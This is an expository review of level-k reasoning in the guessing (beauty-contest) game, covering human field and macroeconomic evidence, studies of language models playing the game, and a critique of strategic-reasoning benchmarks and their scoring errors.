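None of these studies used a person's level in one game to predict her decisions in another. That would be the most useful kind of prediction, but the poor match between people's levels in different laboratory games suggests that it would often fail. The field studies support the narrower claim that people in some markets act sensibly given mistaken beliefs about others, and that their mistakes can last long enough to predict what they will do next in the same market.

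Experience doesn't reliably remove the mistakes. The Texas companies had been through 8,760 hourly auctions before the study began, and they offered about as much power in the second year as in the first, but lottery players moved towards equilibrium. Brown and colleagues suggest that moviegoers stay naive because new ones keep replacing those who have learned. They point out that people aged 12 to 24 buy about a third of the tickets. They call this explanation speculation, and it could explain why moviegoers don't improve but not why they seemed to get worse.

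### Promises about future interest rates

Central banks sometimes promise to keep interest rates low for years, hoping that people will spend more today. Economists call this forward guidance. In standard models even a promise about the distant future has a large effect now, which many economists find implausible.

Lorenzoni (2018), discussing a paper on this puzzle, shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose a household learns that the interest rate will change for a short time many years from now. It wants to spread its spending over all the years before then, so the direct effect on spending today is small. If the change is far enough away, spending today depends almost entirely on the income the household expects. That income depends on what other people spend, which depends on what they expect.

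This makes the economy a kind of beauty contest. A 2020 review by Nagel and colleagues connects experiments on such games with models of this sort. A simple version works like a guessing game with a constant added to the target. Suppose a promise by itself leads each household to spend 1 extra, and each household also spends a fraction b of the extra it expects the others to spend. A household that takes one step of reasoning expects no extra spending from the others, so it spends 1 extra. One that takes two steps expects the others to spend 1 extra, so it spends 1 + b extra.

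| Steps of reasoning | Extra spending if b = 0.5 | Extra spending if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| No limit | 2 | 10 |

Three steps of reasoning produce nearly all of the predicted effect when people respond weakly to each other, but when they respond strongly, most of the effect comes from further steps that hardly anyone in the laboratory takes.

*Monetary Policy, Bounded Rationality, and Incomplete Markets* (Farhi and Werning, 2019), the paper Lorenzoni discussed, puts level-k reasoning into a full model of the economy. Households in the model also face income risks they can't insure against, and sometimes reach a limit on borrowing. Limited reasoning and these financial limits together greatly weaken the effect of a promise about interest rates, especially one about the distant future, but either alone does much less. Households that may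 run out of credit respond little to a distant interest rate directly. In the standard model, the income they expect from other people's spending makes up for this, but households that reason only a few steps don't foresee all of that income.

García-Schmidt and Woodford (2019), in *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?*, use a related idea. In their model, people start with a forecast, work out what would happen if everyone acted on it, and revise it. In some cases this process leads close to the outcome with correct expectations, just as enough steps in the guessing game lead close to 0. It need not do so when a central bank promises to keep interest rates low for a very long time. Some economists had argued that such a policy must eventually lower inflation, because in many models that is the only outcome consistent with correct expectations. In García-Schmidt and Woodford's model, the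 promise raises output and inflation, but by less than some standard analyses predict.

These results could affect which policy rule a central bank should choose. Some rules promise to make up for inflation that was too low by allowing higher inflation later, and they work only if people adjust their expectations today. Dobrew, Gerke and colleagues find in *Monetary policy rules under bounded rationality* that when people's foresight is limited, a plain inflation target can leave them better off than such a rule.

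The macroeconomic work, however, is weaker evidence that people reason in levels than the studies of firms are. Nobody measured how many steps of reasoning households in an actual economy take. Economists already knew that the standard models overstated the effect of promises, and they showed that limited reasoning would reduce the predicted effect. Anything else that made people underestimate their future income, such as not having heard the announcement, would also reduce it.

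### Asking managers about other managers

A more direct approach is to ask people what they believe. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Know That I Know That You Know...?*, surveyed firms about the economy and about what they thought other firms expected. They gave some firms new information and looked at how those firms' beliefs and business decisions changed. They also measured how many steps of reasoning managers took.

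The survey allowed a comparison between two explanations for why people's expectations adjust slowly. In the first, managers can think through any number of layers of "what do the others expect?", but each has different and imperfect information, so they remain unsure of each other's views. The second adds the assumption that managers stop after a few layers. In an earlier version of the study, Coibion and colleagues found little evidence that this addition made the theory fit the data better.

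The survey did find limits to managers' reasoning, but knowing those limits did little to explain managers' expectations once the researchers had allowed for what each manager knew. How far a company thinks about others may matter more when it bids against a dozen known rivals than when it forecasts the whole economy. But the macroeconomic models apply level-k to expectations about the whole economy, and the most direct measurement of those expectations so far gives the models little support.

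## How language models play the game

Some researchers give the guessing game to language models to learn how well they reason about other players. Others want to know whether models can stand in for human subjects, since asking a model a thousand questions is much cheaper than filling a laboratory. A model that reasons well should come close to the target whoever its opponents are, but to stand in for people it should make the same mistakes they do. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests that uses records of people playing the game, also treats choosing well and predicting people as separate tasks.

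In a typical study, a researcher sends the model the rules as text and asks for a number. A setting called temperature controls how random the replies are, so the same question can produce different numbers. The researcher asks many times and treats each reply as if it came from a different player.

### Replaying human experiments

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 scenarios from five earlier studies with human players. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each answered every scenario 50 times. In the prompt, the researchers gave the number of players and the value of p, described the opponents, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with reasons. They also told the model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents.

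These are the average guesses in three scenarios with 18 players and p = 2/3:

| Opponents | People | Claude | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year undergraduates | 29.3 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audiences at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

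All five models guessed lower than the students had. The only models to guess higher than people in any of these scenarios were the two GPT models, which guessed slightly higher when the opponents were game theorists. GPT-4o sorted the 4,000 explanations from all 16 scenarios and found some strategic reasoning in all but 23. Claude's explanations usually stopped after a few steps, while about half of Llama's continued the reasoning indefinitely.

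Alekseenko and colleagues describe the models' play as more sophisticated than people's, but a lower guess isn't always better. The target among Nagel's students was 24.5, so the GPT models' averages of about 22 were close to winning. Llama's 2.8 was further from the target than the students' average.

The researchers also checked six predictions about how guesses should change with the game or the opponents, and the guesses of all five models matched all six. For example, with p = 2/3, Claude's average guess was 8.5 against high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test and 27.9 against low scorers. The prompt gave the model the same abilities as its opponents, so it is hard to tell whether a low guess came from expecting clever opponents or from playing a clever person. The students in Agranov and colleagues' experiment remained the same people when their opponents changed, so their guesses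 are better evidence of adjustment to others.

### The safe choice with two players

With two players, 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o search the 500 explanations from the two-player scenarios for this argument, and it found no instances.

GPT-4o may have missed some, since it was judging an argument that it had not made as a player. But the guesses suggest that the models did not use dominance. The opponent's identity shouldn't matter in this game, yet all five models guessed lower against conference audiences than against students. Claude's average, for instance, fell from 21.7 to 13.9. The researchers still counted this drop as one of the six correct adjustments. Llama averaged 0.9 against the conference audiences, so it mostly chose 0, but it did not give dominance as the reason.

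Extra training in reasoning seems to help, at least in some versions of the game. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, which they updated in 2025, compared three standard models with three *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. They asked each model 100 times and estimated its average number of reasoning steps, τ, with the cognitive hierarchy model:

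| Model | 11 players, p = 2/3 | 2 players, p = 2/3 | 11 players, p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.4 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 |

In the two-player game, OpenAI's o1-preview chose almost exactly as a fully rational player would. Estimates of τ, the average number of reasoning steps players take, are more useful for comparing language models with each other than with people. For Nagel's students in the 2/3 game, Kader and Lee estimate a τ of 0, while Camerer and colleagues estimated 1.1 with a different method.

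All six models did poorly with p = 4/3, where the target lies above the average. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training data mostly covered versions in which each step of reasoning leads to a lower guess. If so, some of the apparent reasoning in the usual game would be a learned tendency to guess lower numbers.

Models from 2026 can follow much longer chains of reasoning. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested four of them on other games, in which each level of reasoning leads to a different choice. When the prompt indicated how far the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the exact right answer in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game, at depths of up to ten levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 percent, mostly because it stopped one level short, though its individual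 steps were usually correct.

The models were worse at inferring the opponent's level from 30 of that opponent's past choices. Under the most favourable conditions, they were right about 80 to 90 percent of the time in one game but less than 3 percent of the time in another. So if such a model guesses 33 in the guessing game, the guess may reflect its predictions about the other players, as a person's guess can. An inability to take a second step is probably not the reason.

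### Does a model have a fixed level?

Larger models tend to guess lower. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the scenario based on Nagel's 2/3 game, the smallest model's guesses averaged 53.0 and the largest's averaged 17.7, though the 8-billion-parameter model guessed higher than the 3-billion-parameter one.

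Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied the effect of model size using six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The study tested each size at five temperatures and two levels of numerical precision, with three ways of framing the task, and with and without instruction tuning, for 360 combinations in all. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training has linked to the kind of game it is playing, and keeps to that level, rather than working out how far to reason in the particular game.

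The evidence from the beauty contest is weak. Teo's models played a single round with p = 2/3, and at moderate temperatures the guesses fell as model size increased among four of the six models. Four models would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and a chance match is more likely than that here because Teo set aside the two models that didn't fit.

One of these, the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged about 0.9 at the lowest precision and 44.5 at a higher one. This looks more like a technical fault than a change in strategy, and Teo treats it as a fault. The other, the 32-billion-parameter model, answered 44.44 almost every time. That is the highest number left after two rounds of removing dominated choices, so a player who has reasoned that far should usually guess well below it.

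Most of the case for a fixed level comes from a different game. In Teo's public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains from contributions, but each player earns more by keeping their tokens. People usually start by giving about half and give less in later rounds. In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

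The 32-billion-parameter model gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But it mostly kept giving the same amount in the last round, even when the prompt said it was the last. Teo takes this as a sign that the model recognises the type of game without reasoning back from its end. The model may instead have learned to be cooperative. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions gave more in the first round than models without this training. A model that keeps giving for this reason may still be able to reason several steps ahead.

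Teo's statistical analysis of the 360 combinations also uses only the public goods game. The models played only one round of the beauty contest, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would change their guesses in a later round.

### What changes over several rounds

Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models over five rounds in *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest*, a short paper from a workshop on theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want) in AI. In each game, four copies of one model chose numbers from 0 to 200, with p = 1/2. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lowered their guesses from round to round, while those with 1.5 and 3 billion hardly changed theirs. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the larger models' guesses fall faster but did not help the smaller ones. So some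 Qwen 2.5 models do respond to earlier rounds, at least in the guessing game.

The researchers then had one model of each size play together and predict the average before each round:

| Round | Actual average | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
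| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The figures Natarajkumar and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that larger models predicted the average more accurately. The 3-billion-parameter model missed by 14 points on average, compared with 19 for the 14-billion model and 22 for the 7-billion one. The smallest model missed by 31, and in the last two rounds it repeated the previous average.

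The models differed more clearly in how they used their predictions. The smallest model often chose a number above the average it had predicted, although the target was half of that average. The larger models' choices matched their stated plans more closely.

In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) analysed games between models available around 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM and Llama 2. In 150 single-round games with p = 2/3, their average choices ranged from 39 to 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. Lu places them between levels 0 and 1, below the levels of human players in earlier studies, though GPT-3.5's average of 38.9 was close to the 36.7 of Nagel's students. These older models also moved towards 0 when they saw past results.

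In another 30 games of six rounds each, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude chose numbers close to 0 by the last round. Lu counted the models' steps of reasoning from the previous round's average and found that they took between 0 and 1.4 steps on average in each round. Their numbers, like those of Nagel's students, could therefore fall a long way without much change in depth of reasoning.

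A model's choices also depended on the other models in the group. Ten copies of PaLM kept choosing about 50 for five rounds, even though they received the results. When the group included even one copy of GPT-3.5, the PaLM copies lowered their choices too.

### Why the studies disagree

Lu's models reasoned less deeply than people, while most of the models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested guessed lower than people. Lu's use of older models may explain part of the difference, but GPT-4's results also differed greatly between Lu's study and Kader and Lee's. Its median choice in Lu's games was 44.4, between levels 0 and 1, while Kader and Lee estimated 2.4 steps of reasoning. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, but they also set up the game differently. Lu's data came from games whose upper limit was a random number of up to 1,000, so the familiar answers of 33 and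 22 usually didn't help.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's results. When Kader and Lee left out the number of players, their estimate for GPT-4 fell from 2.4 steps to 0.8. Alekseenko and colleagues reworded their prompt with synonyms but kept the same rules. In the scenario based on Nagel's 2/3 game, GPT-4o mini's average guess rose from 22.2 to 33.5, close to the human average, while Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. Although individual models' averages shifted, the researchers stress that broad patterns, such as lower guesses against stronger opponents, survived the rewording.

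The description of the opponents also affects models' guesses. Llama's average guess against 17 undergraduates from various faculties was 2.8, but against 17 first-year undergraduates it was 15.9. Teo's prompt gave no description of the other players, and the opponents in the games Lu analysed were other language models. Each study therefore measured how a model responds to a particular description of the game, so it is easy to mistake a difference in wording for a difference in ability when comparing studies.

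The number of rounds adds another difference, since a model that sees past averages can lower its guesses just by reacting to them.

### Models as substitutes for human subjects

To stand in for human players in research, a model must at least reproduce their average guess. Alekseenko and colleagues compared models' guesses with known human averages in 30 cases, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1 percent level in 28 of them. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), an earlier survey by Teo, finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people across several kinds of games. Collecting more answers from a model does not remove a systematic bias.

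The models' guesses also vary too little. In the scenario based on Nagel's 2/3 game, the standard deviation of the models' guesses ranged from 2.6 to 7.2, compared with 20.0 for the students. Fifty replies from one model are more like one person answering 50 times than like 50 people. Teo found that a higher temperature spreads the replies around a model's usual answer but doesn't produce the separate groups of guesses found among people. Combining models with different settings brought the spread closer to the human level.

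In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) tried to create different kinds of players by giving models roles. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o played the two-player game as first-year students or as professors with expert knowledge of game theory. The researchers chose these two models because their earlier results were close to people's or to the best choice, 0. Choosing models this way is reasonable for reproducing a known experiment, but a researcher planning a new one has no human results to guide the choice.

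Lu suggests a more modest use, in which researchers try out designs on models before paying for a human experiment. A model can then get the average wrong as long as it predicts which changes to the game will matter. In tests of emotion, models met this standard only in part. In the human experiment, angry players chose less well than a control group, while sad players did not differ significantly from it. All five of Alekseenko and colleagues' models guessed higher in the anger scenario than in the neutral one, as expected. But four of them also guessed higher in the sadness scenario, and Gemini's average rose from 0.04 to 13.7. A researcher who piloted the experiment on those four would have expected an effect of sadness that the human experiment did not find.

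### How people play against models

Even a model that copied human play perfectly wouldn't show how people behave when they know they are facing a model. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied this behaviour in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, using 72 students, few of whom had seen the game before. Each student played a three-player game with p = 2/3 for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

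| | Against students | Against language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share who chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18 points on average. More than a third chose a higher one, by about 7 points on average. Much of the overall drop came from the students who switched to 0.

The students always faced the models after playing several games against people, so some may have lowered their guesses because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, they had played other versions of the game before the three-player game against people, and in those sessions the average drop was only 4.1 points and no longer statistically significant. The share of zero guesses still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, though with only borderline significance (p = 0.066).

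Barak and Costa-Gomes report that students with high strategic ability were more likely than others to choose 0 against the models. Students counted as highly able if they chose 0 in at least one two-player game, responded correctly to known numbers, and made a choice that fitted their own predictions about others. However, this difference was also borderline, and the researchers give the group's size as 12 in one place and 17 in another. We can therefore be more confident that some students changed their choices than about which students did.

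Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. The three players would also have split the prize equally if they had all chosen any other number.

Both groups misjudged their opponents, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The researchers had asked each model for one number, and both had answered 50. Any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, so the students who chose 0 still won the prize.

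## Whether the game works as a benchmark of strategic ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Several benchmarks now include the guessing game as a test of strategic reasoning. These benchmarks are useful only if they have *construct validity*, meaning that they measure the ability their users think they measure.

### Winning against recorded players

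*BehaviorBench* has twelve tasks in four categories, and the only task in its strategic decision-making category is the guessing game with p = 2/3. The opponents are people who played the game on MobLab, an online platform for economic games. A model is given the group's average in earlier rounds and picks a whole number from 0 to 100 for the next one. Its score is the share of contests it wins against the recorded human guesses, over 1,000 test examples.

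The table compares this score with two others from the same benchmark. One is accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the International Economics Olympiad. The other is how far a model's first-round guesses would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of people's guesses.

| Model | Contests won | Economics questions | Distance from people's first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 83.1% | 19.5 |
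| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 78.4% | 25.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 95.2% | 19.1 |
| OSim-8B | 14% | 68.5% | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 95.6% | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 92.7% | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 95.6% | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% | 65.8% | 15.3 |
| Centaur-70B | 4% | 37.7% | 15.7 |

The top score of 17 percent is hard to interpret because the published results don't include the group sizes or the human players' win rate. If ties are split, the average player in a group of n wins one contest in n, so 17 percent would be excellent in a class of 30 and poor in a group of four. Even an excellent forecaster would often lose in a large group, because someone else is likely to land closer to the target by luck.

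With 1,000 examples, a score of 17 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 could easily be noise. The gap between either of them and GPT-5.4 could not.

GPT-5.4 answered almost all the economics questions correctly but won half as often as GPT-4.1, an older model without special training in reasoning. The distances from people's guesses in the last column may explain why. A model that always answers 0 has a distance equal to the average human guess. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both have a distance of 35.5, which is close to the average first guess in many student groups, so both probably answered 0 nearly every time in the first round, when 0 hardly ever wins. If so, their low win rates partly reflect a poor choice of answer against these opponents rather than an inability to reason.

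Llama 3.3 70B and Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, matched the spread of human first guesses more closely than the leading models did, but won less often. Winning requires predicting the group's average rather than guessing like a typical member.

After the first round, a model can guess well with very little reasoning about others. In Nagel's sessions, the best guess was often two steps below the previous average, meaning two-thirds of two-thirds of it, so a program that multiplied the last average by 4/9 might do well. *BehaviorBench* compares 20 language models with each other but not with a simple rule like this. If such a rule also won 17 percent of contests, that score would be little evidence of strategic reasoning.

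Training could also raise the score. The researchers prepared about 85,000 examples from the same platform, MobLab, each pairing a history of play with a winning number. A model trained on them might win more often because it has learned how MobLab's players usually behave, without being any better at predicting a different group.

A high win rate would still show skill at predicting what these particular people will do next. It would not show that the model can influence opponents or respond to their reactions, since the recorded players can't react. The benchmark's leaderboard uses "mean win rate" differently, for the average share of other models that a model outperforms across tasks. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on that measure for predictions about individuals, but it did not necessarily win the most guessing games.

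### The same guesses under two scoring rules

*BehaviorBench* at least uses a scoring rule that matches the game's own. Other benchmarks give higher scores to guesses closer to the equilibrium, which can reverse the order in which the game's rules would rank the players.

Suppose three models guess 0, 18 and 22 against a large group whose average guess is 36.73, the first-round average among Nagel's students. The target is two-thirds of that, about 24.5, so the guess of 22 misses by 2.5, 18 by 6.5 and 0 by 24.5. Scoring the models by closeness to the equilibrium of 0 would reverse this ranking.

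The correct order depends on the opponents:

| Average of the group | Target | Order by closeness to the target | Order by closeness to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.7 (Nagel's students) | 24.5 | 22, 18, 0 | 0, 18, 22 |
| 19.0 (audiences at game theory conferences) | 12.7 | 18, 22, 0 | 0, 18, 22 |
| 3.0 (a group that has nearly converged) | 2.0 | 0, 18, 22 | 0, 18, 22 |

The lower of two guesses is closer to the target whenever the target is below their midpoint. So 0 beats 18 only if the target is below 9, which requires an average below 13.5. Few groups of people average that low on their first attempt. Scoring a model's guess by its distance from equilibrium therefore penalises guesses that correctly allow for opponents who stop after a step or two of reasoning.

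Zhang and Sarkar note that GAMA-Bench, another set of games for language models, scores the guessing game this way. Such a score can measure whether a model gives the theoretical solution, but it shouldn't be used to decide which model plays better against people.

### A two-player version that tests dominance

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, included the guessing game among dozens of questionnaires and tasks. They tested 20 models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o, and used the game to measure "iterative reasoning". Two copies of the same model each named a number from 0 to 100 in a single round with p = 2/3. The winner earned 100 points, and each copy earned 50 if they tied. But the rationality score depended only on the number:

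score = (100 − number) / 100.

With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the dominant choice and a model doesn't need to predict its opponent's guess. It can get a perfect score by working this out or by recalling the famous puzzle's answer, and neither requires iterative reasoning about another player. A model that reasons in steps from 50 scores only 0.67 after one step and 0.78 after two, while random guesses average 0.50.

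The score also doesn't depend on who won. If one copy picks 49 and the other picks 50, the first earns all 100 points in the game but gets a rationality score of 0.51.

Zhou and colleagues then averaged this score with results from other games, counting defection as rational in the prisoner's dilemma and keeping one's tokens as rational in the public goods game. Most models scored below people on this average, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that games are too complex for the models. But almost all the models scored above people in a separate category where cooperation and coordination counted as rational. A general tendency to cooperate would lower the first score and raise the second, even in a model that understood every game.

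The two-player version is still a useful test of whether a model recognises a dominant choice, which many people miss. It needs only a different name and a score that separates 0 from every other answer.

### Knowing the answer in advance

Descriptions of the guessing game, its solution and typical human results have been in print for decades, so a large language model has probably been trained on them, a problem testers call *contamination*. Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove it. A model can do well by reproducing a number from its training data, whether that is the equilibrium of 0 when the score is closeness to equilibrium or the usual target among students, often in the low twenties, when it plays against students.

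Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have recalled answers from similar questionnaires. *BehaviorBench* has an additional risk because its MobLab records are public online. The researchers kept everyone in their test set out of the data they used to train their own models, but they cannot control what data other companies use.

Zhang and Sarkar describe two studies from 2026 that suggest recall is a serious problem in other games. Nie and colleagues replaced well-known games with randomly generated payoff tables, and the models did much worse. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the equilibrium moved, but the models kept playing the familiar strategy.

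Something similar may have happened when Kader and Lee's models did poorly with p = 4/3. A tester can check for it by choosing a rule with an unfamiliar solution. For example, Hanaki and colleagues set the target at 20 plus two-thirds of the others' average, which puts the equilibrium at 60. A model that guesses 0 in this game is probably repeating the answer to the standard two-thirds game. Human results are also available for this version, as they would not be for a newly invented rule.

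### One number and unnamed opponents

Each player in a guessing game gives one number per round, and an AI model's guess is ambiguous for the same reasons a person's is. A guess of 22 may come from predicting an average of 33, from multiplying 50 by two-thirds twice out of habit, or from recalling the number.

Testers can narrow down how a model reached its number by also asking it to predict the average of the others' numbers. If it predicts 33 and chooses 22, its choice is correct given that prediction. If it predicts 50 and chooses 22, it has either miscalculated or used some other method. This helps only if the stated prediction is a good guide to how the model chooses.

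Prompts also need to describe the opponents. The basic guessing-game prompt in *BehaviorBench* gives the number of other players but not whether they are beginners or experts. Since the best of the three guesses above changes with the group, a model's result depends partly on which group it assumes. Zhou and colleagues' prompt described the opponent as another human, although it was a copy of the same model. This doesn't change the best choice in the two-player guessing game, but it could matter in games where a player must decide whether to trust the other.

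Even if these problems were fixed, one game would be a narrow basis for a score called "strategic decision-making". People's levels of reasoning in guessing games did not predict their levels in undercutting games, and we have no reason to assume models' results carry over any better.

### The same games as business decisions

A model may also do badly because a game's wording is abstract. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) checked this in other games with three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two choices, a version of poker and a game about finding a player with a hidden role. In each game, the model had to work out something it couldn't see, such as how often its opponent chose each option.

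One study asked language models directly about a hidden fact and also trained a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict that fact from the models' internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tasks, so the internal activity contained information that the answers left out.

Sobotka and colleagues then retold the two-choice games as financial decisions and the hidden-role game as a search for a corporate spy. The results about hidden information held up, so abstract wording doesn't seem to have caused the gap between the models' statements and what the probe could find. Because the new stories kept the players, options and payoffs the same, they address the objection about wording but not the objection that simple games leave out most of what makes real decisions difficult.

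The study also shows that inferring beliefs from choices can be misleading. In the repeated two-choice games, a player who responded optimally to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model in about 95 percent of games. A low score in these games could therefore come from failing to use information rather than failing to infer it.

Sobotka and colleagues gave models three versions of a task in which the opponent was one of two types. The larger models were worst at identifying the type in the hardest version, but they also chose the best action most often in that version. Anyone who scored only their actions would have concluded that they understood their opponents best there. A model could likewise win a guessing game without having a good explanation of why the others guess as they do.

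### When the scoring program makes mistakes

A benchmark can also produce false results through ordinary software errors. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found several when they rechecked their earlier study. That study covered 1,855 games between seven models, none of them guessing games.

One was a bluffing game in which each player gets a secret value from 1 to 6, claims that value or a higher one, and decides how high the opponent's claim must be before they challenge it. A challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for challenging an honest claim.

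The researchers limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Some reasoning models used up the limit before answering and returned nothing. The program then filled in a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff, without reporting an error. This happened in 1,274 of 1,280 replies from Kimi K2 and 1,101 of 1,280 from GPT-5-mini.

The original study also compared the models with the wrong equilibrium. It used a bluffing rate of 34 percent for players with values of 3 or less, based on payoffs that differed from the game's. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later calculated an equilibrium in which players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and those with a 3 are honest, so the correct rate is two-thirds.

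The two errors happened to reinforce each other. The filled-in claims lowered the average bluffing rate to 34.4 percent by the last two rounds, and the original study reported that models were converging on the equilibrium. Among real replies, the rate varied between 48 and 64 percent and did not settle on either target.

Other findings changed too:

| Original result | What the recheck found |
|---|---|
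| Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell to 76 percent | It stayed between 89 and 95 percent once empty replies no longer counted as defection |
| Models that were good at one kind of strategic task tended to be bad at another | Only four models had enough valid replies for the comparison, too few for a significant result |
| Rewording the bluffing game eliminated bluffing | The analysis had recorded missing data as zero bluffs |

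With the last error corrected, GPT-4o mini bluffed in 8 percent of cases under the original wording and in 65 to 67 percent under two plainer descriptions of the same game. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in 58 to 59 percent of cases under all three wordings. The plainer versions also displayed the range of legal claims more prominently, so it is unclear which change affected GPT-4o mini. Either way, comparing the two models under only one wording would have been a poor guide to how they play in general.

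A guessing game is vulnerable to the same mistakes. Suppose a model's real guesses average 30, which gives it a score of 0.70 under the formula in *Rationality Check!*. If one reply in five is blank and the program records it as 0, the score rises to 0.76. In the sealed-bid auction in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study, the program replaced unusable replies with the equilibrium bid, so a model that hardly ever answered appeared to bid perfectly.

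Formatting problems can also lower scores. In *BehaviorBench*, two models from the Socrates family got none of the four-option economics questions right, although random answers would be right about a quarter of the time. The models probably failed to answer in the required form, so their 2 percent win rate in the guessing game may have little to do with strategy either.

### Games that give every level its own answer

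Zhang and Sarkar propose that a game should be used to measure levels of reasoning only if each level in the tested range leads to a different choice. Some games that researchers use for this purpose fail that condition. Suppose two players each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player claims everything else, and a level-2 player claims the original bundle again, so the choice doesn't distinguish level 2 from level 0.

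The guessing game has two weaknesses as a benchmark of strategic ability. With p = 2/3 and whole numbers, the usual sequence is 50, 33, 22, 15, 10, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1, with a different number for each level of reasoning. But these numbers aren't the only best responses when the closest guess takes the whole prize, and a model can produce the sequence just by repeatedly multiplying by two-thirds.

Zhang and Sarkar designed a game that avoids both problems. Five players sit in a ring, and each asks for a number of points from 1 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour gets 10 extra points, and a player who asks for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour gets 3 extra. A level-0 player asks for 20. If both neighbours do that, asking for 17 earns 27 points, so 17 is the level-1 choice. Level-2 and level-3 players ask for 14 and 11.

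At level 4, subtracting 3 is no longer the best response, so a model that subtracts 3 each time gives the wrong answer. If both neighbours ask for 11, undercutting them by 3 earns only 18 points, while asking for 18 earns 21, so a level-4 player asks for 18. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, after which it returns to 20.

Such games can show where a mistake occurred. In Zhang and Sarkar's version of the 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70 points, and the right answer against the highest-level opponent is 50. The models usually used this opponent's past choices to predict correctly what it would do. But in 64 of 80 trials they then asked for 70, the level-0 amount. Someone who saw only the low scores would have thought the models had misunderstood the opponent, when they had failed to act on their predictions.

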